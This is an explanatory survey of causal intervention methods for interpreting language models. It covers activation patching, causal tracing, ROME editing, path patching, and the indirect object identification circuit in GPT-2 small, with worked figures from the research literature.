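# Causal intervention methods for language models, from activation patching to attribution graphs

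## Intervening on the inside of a language model, and why the number of interventions matters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers design the training process, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

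Causal intervention is one way to find them. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, changes one internal quantity partway through, lets the computation finish, and measures the effect on the output. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and researchers still use it as a test case.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" becomes 14 tokens, one for each of the 13 words and one for the comma. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position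 that every layer reads from and adds to.

The model has 12 layers, and each layer makes two additions to the stream x. Twelve attention heads make the first, and a block of neurons, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), makes the second:

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x(next layer) = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. At every position a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at each position s up to and including t, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

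A(t, s) = softmax over s of [ q(t) · k(s) / √64 ]

These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head's output at position t is the weighted sum of the values, which an output matrix W_O maps back to 768 numbers:

h(t) = W_O · Σ A(t, s) v(s)

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, follow earlier work in splitting an attention head into two parts. The QK part, made up of the query and key matrices, determines where the head draws information from. The OV part, made up of the value and output matrices, determines what the head copies from there. Since a head draws only on its own position and earlier ones, changing a late token cannot alter anything the model computes at an earlier position.

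The MLP acts on each position separately. Each of its 3,072 neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries at that position, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Every head and MLP takes a normalised copy of the stream as input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by the size of what remains and applies a learned rescaling. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and takes the dot product of the final vector with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results are raw scores called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The logits would be a plain sum of contributions without the division in the normalisation, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one component on the logits depends somewhat on what all the others have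 added.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues introduced the task that most of these methods have had to face, indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model should continue with the other name. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a pair of prompts that differ in one word:

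- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: John)

The usual yardstick on this pair is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. With the clean prompt as the reference, it is

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

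on both prompts, so that it comes out positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. An intervention that carries the model from one behaviour to the other moves this number across zero.

The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and at that value the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting also cancels the contribution of any component that raises the score of every name equally, but it does not remove a fixed preference for one name. Nanda found that a constant in GPT-2 small favours John over Mary by about 1, against a total logit difference of about 3, and recommends averaging over pairs with the names exchanged so that the preference cancels.

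The logit difference compares two candidates, so a model can do well on it without outputting the right name. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of Wang and colleagues' sentences, yet gave the right name a mean probability of 49 percent. In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the model's most probable next token was right 92 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent on its own set of IOI prompts.

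The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Here the two prompts share both names, the order in which the names first appear and the grammar. Only the giver changes, and with it the identity and position of the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this with two other corruptions. Exchanging John and Mary in both clauses ("Mary and John", then Mary as the giver) changes who the indirect object is but keeps its position fixed. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reveals nearly every component involved. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, so their results can differ from those obtained by changing only the giver without either being wrong.

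IOI is convenient for experiments because the answer is a single token and researchers can vary the template in controlled ways. But it is a narrow test, and GPT-2 small is a weak model. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-2 small scored 10 percent or less on all the other tasks, which covered arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science. They caution that larger models may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms.

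### Why changing a component is better evidence than watching it

Suppose a researcher finds that the output of one head differs reliably between sentences in which John gives the bag and sentences in which Mary does. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the giver from that output, and it never makes a mistake. Neither result shows that the model uses the head's output to pick the next word. The residual stream carries everything that earlier components have added to it, including information that no later step uses to produce the answer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and advise using probes only to generate hypotheses.

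Attention patterns can be similarly misleading. A head that attends strongly from the last token to "Mary" may not be fetching the answer, because its OV part may copy something irrelevant to the choice of name. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses of circuits that researchers assembled by hand from attention patterns.

An intervention tests the dependence itself. The researcher overwrites the head's output, leaves every other part of the computation to run by its ordinary rules, and reads off the logit difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the size of the effect in the notation of causal statistics:

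effect = | L(x | do(a = a′)) − L(x) |

Here x is the prompt, L is the logit difference or another measure, a is the activation (any number or vector that the model computes while processing the prompt), and a′ is its replacement. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. If the effect is large, the output depended on a, because the experimenter changed nothing else directly.

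A small effect is harder to interpret. It shows that the answer did not depend on that one activation alone, and Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others are disabled. The replacement value also matters. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carried, relevant or not, and can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Mueller and colleagues therefore favour values that the model would compute on some other input. Activation patching follows this idea by replacing an activation with its value from a run on another prompt.

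### Nodes, edges and circuits

Researchers draw the model as a graph to organise many such experiments. A node is a component whose output they can replace, such as a head, an MLP, a single neuron, or any of these at one token position. An edge is the dependence of a later node on the output of an earlier one. Edges can skip layers because the residual stream is a running sum, so a head in layer 12 can directly read what a head in layer 1 added. The layer-1 head can also affect the layer-12 head indirectly, by changing what the layers in between add. Replacing the layer-1 head's output alters both routes, whereas intervening on the edge between the two heads alters only the direct one.

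A circuit is a subgraph of nodes and edges that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. They can test this by replacing everything outside the subgraph with values from other prompts and measuring how much of the logit difference remains. They also choose how finely to divide the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes graphs that range from whole heads and MLPs down to individual neurons, with or without a separate node for each token position. In an earlier usage, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own, the nodes were features, which are meaningful directions in activation space and need not coincide with any single head or neuron.

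### Counting the experiments

Each replacement requires its own forward pass, one complete run of the model from tokens to logits. The finer the division of the model, the more runs a full sweep takes. These are the numbers for GPT-2 small on the 14-token clean prompt:

| What the researcher replaces | Arithmetic | Forward passes for one prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| One head, at all positions together | 12 × 12 | 144 |
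| One head at one position | 144 × 14 | 2,016 |
| One neuron, at all positions together | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| One neuron at one position | 36,864 × 14 | 516,096 |
| One edge between components, at all positions together | 28,512 + 3,744 + 78 + 157 | 32,491 |
| One connection between neurons in different layers, at all positions together | 66 × 3,072 × 3,072 | about 623 million |

The edge count comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Twelve layers form 66 pairs, and each pair of layers contains 144 pairs of heads. An earlier head can feed the query, key or value of a later one, which gives 66 × 144 × 3 = 28,512 edges between heads. Another 3,744 edges connect a head with an MLP or the token embedding, 78 connect the MLPs and the embedding with each other, and 157 lead into the output.

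Most of these edges probably matter little. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a statistical test of all 28,512 head-to-head edges kept 1,051, fewer than 4 percent. Most runs in a sweep of every edge would test connections of no interest, but the researcher cannot tell in advance which ones those are.

The John and Mary prompts first differ at the tenth token, so every activation at the first nine positions is the same in both runs, and replacements there can be skipped because they change nothing. The remaining five positions require 720 replacements of a head at a position, or 184,320 of a neuron at a position. If the corrupted prompts change all the names, most of the skipped replacements are needed again.

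The number of interventions also grows with the number of sentence pairs. A single pair is a noisy sample, and Wang and colleagues averaged each of their measurements over more than 200 pairs. At one run per edge and pair, testing every edge of GPT-2 small on 200 pairs would take about 6.5 million forward passes. Syed and colleagues left edge-by-edge activation patching out of their comparisons on this model because it required too much compute. Splitting edges by token position also enlarges the graph. Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

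Testing combinations of components takes even more interventions. Removing components one at a time can miss a pair that compensate for each other, so a thorough check of a circuit would remove its parts in every combination. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample.

Researchers do not need to run every intervention in the table. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to patching, since researchers can replace a head at all positions at once, then test individual positions only for the heads that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this coarse-to-fine approach. However, effects of opposite sign at different positions can cancel in a coarse measurement. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by estimated effect, once with such cancellation and once without, and 17 percent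 of the top 1 percent of edges differed between the two rankings. Rankings from different samples of sentences differed by only 4 percent.

Later methods address this number in different ways. Some estimate the effects of many interventions from a few runs, some automate the search, and some change the units on which researchers intervene. Researchers also faced two other problems. Single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Patching* that each new task needs its own carefully built prompt pairs, and that the design of these pairs affects which circuit researchers find.

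## Activation patching and causal tracing

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run on a second prompt. If the two prompts differ in a single detail and the answer changes, the activation carried that detail and later layers used it. For the John and Mary pair, Nanda proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("... John gave the bag to") and store every activation.
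2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("... Mary gave the bag to") and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

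normalised effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference. Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a head raises it to −1.5, the effect is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, a quarter of the gap. John is still more likely than the right answer, but by a factor of about 4.5 rather than 20. A head whose clean output lowers the logit difference to −3.6 has an effect of −0.1, which means that its output makes the right answer less likely relative to John.

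Nanda patches the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only the state at the giver's name restores the answer "Mary". After a transition around layers 7 and 8, only the state at the last token does. So in those layers the information moves directly from the giver's name to the last token, without passing through the words in between. Nanda cautions that the result shows where the information is, not what the model does with it. The heads in layers 7 and 8 might be moving the giver's name, or a signal that this name has appeared before.

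### Gender bias: direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) adapted the idea of a mediator from causal statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

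One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which in this case is 3.1% / 22.4% ≈ 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 31.5% / 2.4% ≈ 13.1. They then defined three quantities, each as a proportional change in the ratio:

- Total effect: change "nurse" to "man". Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
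- Direct effect: change the word, but hold the mediator at its value for "nurse".
- Indirect effect: keep "nurse", but set the mediator to its value for "man".

An activation patch measures the indirect effect. Over 2,873 sentences about professions, GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 112, against 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. Replacing the 4 percent of neurons with the largest effects had the same effect as replacing all of them. In a separate set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, replacing the attention patterns of 10 heads had the same effect as replacing those of all 144.

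Neurons had much larger effects together than separately. In GPT-2 small, the individual indirect effects added up to 4.0, whereas replacing all neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues attribute the gap to synergy between neurons, but their use of a ratio as the metric probably explains part of it. Effects on a ratio multiply, so many small effects that add up to 4 would compound to about e⁴ ≈ 55 even if no neuron influenced another. The logit difference avoids this problem because it is on a logarithmic scale, where such effects add.

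### Facts: causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method they called causal tracing to study where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") rather than writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle" each time.

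They averaged their results over 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. This effect in the middle layers was the new finding. States near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected just before the model outputs its answer.

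To find which components produced this state, Meng and colleagues first restored individual MLP and attention outputs, which had almost no effect. They then restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. They also inserted the clean residual state while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. From this they hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes its last token. The last token is not always the decisive one, since for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi".

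The ten-layer windows make the result harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring a window with the sum of the effects of restoring its layers one by one. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. A window may block corrupted information that would otherwise re-enter between the patched layers, or its layers may jointly produce an effect that no single layer produces. They advise patching single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the window as a whole.

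### Interchange interventions

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the same operation separately and called it an interchange intervention, in work that includes *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They used it to test a complete hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. In the procedure described in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model with named variables, then matches the variables to parts of the network.

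Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activation thought to hold a + b from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, which is the answer to neither problem. Unlike an ordinary patching sweep, which shows only that a component matters, this test also checks what the component represents.

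*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the accuracy of such predictions to measure how closely the network follows the hypothesised algorithm. It also defines swaps for variables that the network spreads over many units. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and colleagues trained networks to have the hypothesised structure.

### Why the direction of the patch matters

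Meng and colleagues restored clean values in a corrupted run, while Vig and colleagues inserted values from an altered prompt into the run on the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising, or patching clean values into a corrupted run, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas noising, or patching corrupted values into a clean run, tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

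Their example is a component C that depends on two others, A and B. Let each be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run:

| Circuit | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, no recovery | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, full recovery | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C changes the output in both directions. Patching only from clean to corrupted misses A and B in the AND circuit, and patching only from corrupted to clean misses them in the OR circuit.

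Both cases occur in transformers. A head that needs both an earlier head's output and some other input behaves like an AND gate. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an imperfect OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so researchers could still tell from the remaining 30 percent that the original component mattered.

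Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A late component's clean value already reflects the clean computation before it, so patching it can restore the answer even if the model needs a dozen earlier components to produce that value. The corrupted run also contains everything the two prompts share, so patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find components that respond to political leaders in general.

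### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices affect the results. They compared Gaussian noise with swapping key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16. With token swaps, the peak was a fifth to a half as high and hard to distinguish from its surroundings. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token swaps gave sharper results than noise.

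Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, and offer some evidence from the IOI task. Name mover heads, which copy a name to the output, normally put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After a token swap they attended in the same way to the new indirect object, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend token swaps where a suitable replacement of the same token length exists.

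The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected, because a probability cannot fall below zero. After the swap, the model gave the original indirect object a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. Head 10 in layer 11, which works against the correct answer, scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected the head when they used it.

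The metric also affects the evidence for Meng and colleagues' claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at that token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the corruption Meng and colleagues used, the ratio was 1.74 for probability but 0.77 for logit difference, so the last token no longer had the larger effect under logit difference.

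The choice of token to corrupt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the giver's name in the IOI prompt, they missed most of the name movers, but when they changed the two names in the first clause instead, almost every method found all three. They suggest trying several corruptions.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a second experiment, in which they edited facts using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the output matrix of one MLP as a table that maps a key vector for the subject to a value vector for the fact. It changes the matrix so that the subject's key retrieves a new value, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, the edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues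 took this as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the agreement also held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine different layers, and scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

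If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came on an artificial task that,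 like causal tracing, required the model to output the right answer from a noised subject.

Hase and colleagues still see value in tracing, which helped to identify the last subject token and the role of the MLPs. In their view, it shows where a run carries the information, not where an edit can best change it. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. That conjecture fits the finding that edits succeed at many layers, but it fits less well with the facts that Hase and colleagues traced to layers outside the middle range. It also implies that a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

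Wang and Veitch (2025) take this objection further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to the model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model, so they conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. Their argument applies less directly to activation patching, because an optimised edit can add new information almost anywhere, whereas a patch inserts only a value that the model computed on a real prompt.

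### One forward pass per patch

At one forward pass per patch, sweeping a larger model quickly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 passes for a single prompt pair. Patching each of the model's 307,200 MLP neurons at every position takes about 31 million.

Averaging over facts and noise samples multiplies the number of runs. With ten-token prompts, a sweep like that of Meng and colleagues restores 480 residual-stream states per fact, one per run, so ten noise samples for each of 1,000 facts bring the total to 4.8 million runs. Restoring windows of layers doesn't reduce this number, because each position of the window needs its own run. Patching between pairs of components takes far more runs, and Nanda proposed a gradient-based approximation to avoid running most of these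 patches.

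## Path patching and automated circuit search in GPT-2 small

Patching a head's output changes every path from that head to the logits at once. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these paths. It changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver.

### How path patching works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting both from zero) directly affects the query of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues take an IOI sentence and a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to". They then run the model four times:

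1. Run the three-name sentence and store every activation.
2. Run the IOI sentence and store every activation.
3. Run the IOI sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and freeze every other head at its output from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations. Record the query that head 9.9 would now compute.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with nothing frozen. Overwrite the query of head 9.9 with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

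Without the freezing in run 3, head 7.9 could also change the query through a head in layer 8. The MLPs are recomputed, so a path through an MLP still counts as direct. Wang and colleagues chose to recompute them because the task mainly requires moving names between token positions, which only attention heads can do.

The stored activations from runs 1 and 2 can be reused for every test on a sentence pair, and run 3 can record the inputs of many receivers at once. But run 4 has to be repeated for each pair of sender and receiver, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the underlying graph as having an edge between every component and all earlier ones. If n components act one after another, there are n(n − 1)/2 edges, so doubling n roughly quadruples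 the number of tests. GPT-2 XL has about 8 times as many attention heads as GPT-2 small (1,200 against 144) but about 74 times as many edges between heads (2,115,000 against 28,512).

Wang and colleagues avoided most of these tests by working backwards. They first tested which heads affect the logits directly, then which heads affect those heads, and so on. Each sweep tests at most 144 senders against one receiver or a small group of receivers, so the seven sweeps they describe for the main circuit need about 1,000 tests per sentence pair. However, this method misses any head that matters only through a component they did not follow up.

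### The IOI circuit

A simple procedure correctly completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other, "Mary". Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act and attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
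| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", attend to the first "John" | Record at "and" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "and" | Provide the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
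| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the last token, with varied attention | Mostly copy names once the name movers are disabled |

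The first sweep, with the logits as receiver, identified five heads. Patching the direct path from 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at each name through a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For 10.7 and 11.10, the figure was 98 percent with the sign of the matrix reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

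The next sweep used the name movers' queries as receivers, since the query determines where a head attends. This revealed the four S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Patching the paths from all four heads at once shifted the name movers' attention from Mary towards John.

Wang and colleagues then asked what these four heads pass on. They replaced the heads' outputs with values from sentences in which only one property differed. Reversing the position of the repeated name took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing its identity took it only to 1.77, and reversing both took it to −3.16. The following formula fits the results with a mean error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

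logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the identity variable is 0 if the name is random. The model relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is. The duplicate token and induction heads supply most of the position signal. Altering that signal in their outputs caused at least 88 percent of the drop caused by altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

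The 26 heads make up 1.1 percent of the model's pairs of head and token position. The circuit contains no MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them at once reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit depends on them. The study does not explain what they do.

Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, repeating the indirect object should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name first 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

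### Backup heads

After finding the three name mover heads, Wang and colleagues disabled them all at once to see whether they had missed any. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. In a new sweep, they found that other heads now affected the logits directly. They kept the eight strongest that were not already in another class, with a threshold of 2 percent, and named them backup name mover heads.

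Of the eight heads, four attend and copy much as the name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The recovery also came partly from the negative heads, which pushed less strongly against the right answer. One of them, head 10.7, even began to push towards it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may have caused backup heads to form. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so it might favor models that have substitutes for those parts. They did not test the idea. Backup heads make single interventions unreliable, because removing a name mover understates its normal contribution, and removing a backup head while the name movers work shows almost no effect.

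### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. To run a circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. Averaging keeps whatever the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name is the answer. F is the average logit difference, and M is the whole model.

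- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit scored about 3.10 against the model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87 percent.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set of heads K in the circuit. If the circuit lacks a substitute that the model has, removing K hurts the circuit much more than the model.
- Minimality requires that every head v make a difference in at least one setting, so that for some K, removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score.

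The minimality test went well. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, for instance, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Some heads passed only narrowly. The weakest backup heads changed the score by about 1 percent of the model's logit difference, and only after all the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

The circuit failed the hardest form of the completeness test, in which Wang and colleagues built the set K greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap. The gap reached 3.09, most of the model's original logit difference, whereas it stayed small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. One greedily built set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. These sets usually mixed classes in ways that the researchers could not interpret, so they could not tell what the circuit was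 missing.

They also compared the circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker ones. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Removing heads at random or class by class easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, while greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the worse explanation.

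### From single paths to any set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching on one connection at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues generalised it to any set of paths from input to output. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, but notes that on its own it only identifies important heads.

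Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the network computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each occurrence its own copy, which they call "treeifying" because the graph becomes a tree in which no two paths share an input. To test the claim that f₁ ignores the output of f₀, the researcher replaces the innermost copy with a different input and leaves the other three unchanged.

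A hypothesis is then a list of paths that matter. All other paths receive a counterfactual input, and the researcher measures how much the output changes on average:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the unlisted paths altered) / (average change with every path altered)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "N" and predicts "athan". In the simplest account, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head matches that record against the current token. On ordinary web text, this account explained only 28.2 percent of the effect of the two induction heads. The figure rose to 48.6 percent when the account also allowed the first-layer heads to process the matched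 tokens, and to 55.2 percent when it allowed matches over three tokens.

The simple hypothesis described a real mechanism but left out most of what the heads were doing. To find the rest, they looked at the tokens where the hypothesis failed. One head also seemed to copy earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding text matched. Adding the paths for this "parroting" raised the proportion explained to 73.5 percent.

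Like the faithfulness score, the measure tests only whether the listed paths are sufficient. If several identical components determine the output by majority vote, any list that contains a majority fully explains the output, and the other components go undetected.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of paths does not specify what any component computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that tests this too. It starts from a written hypothesis about what each important component represents, then makes every replacement that should preserve the model's behavior if the hypothesis is true.

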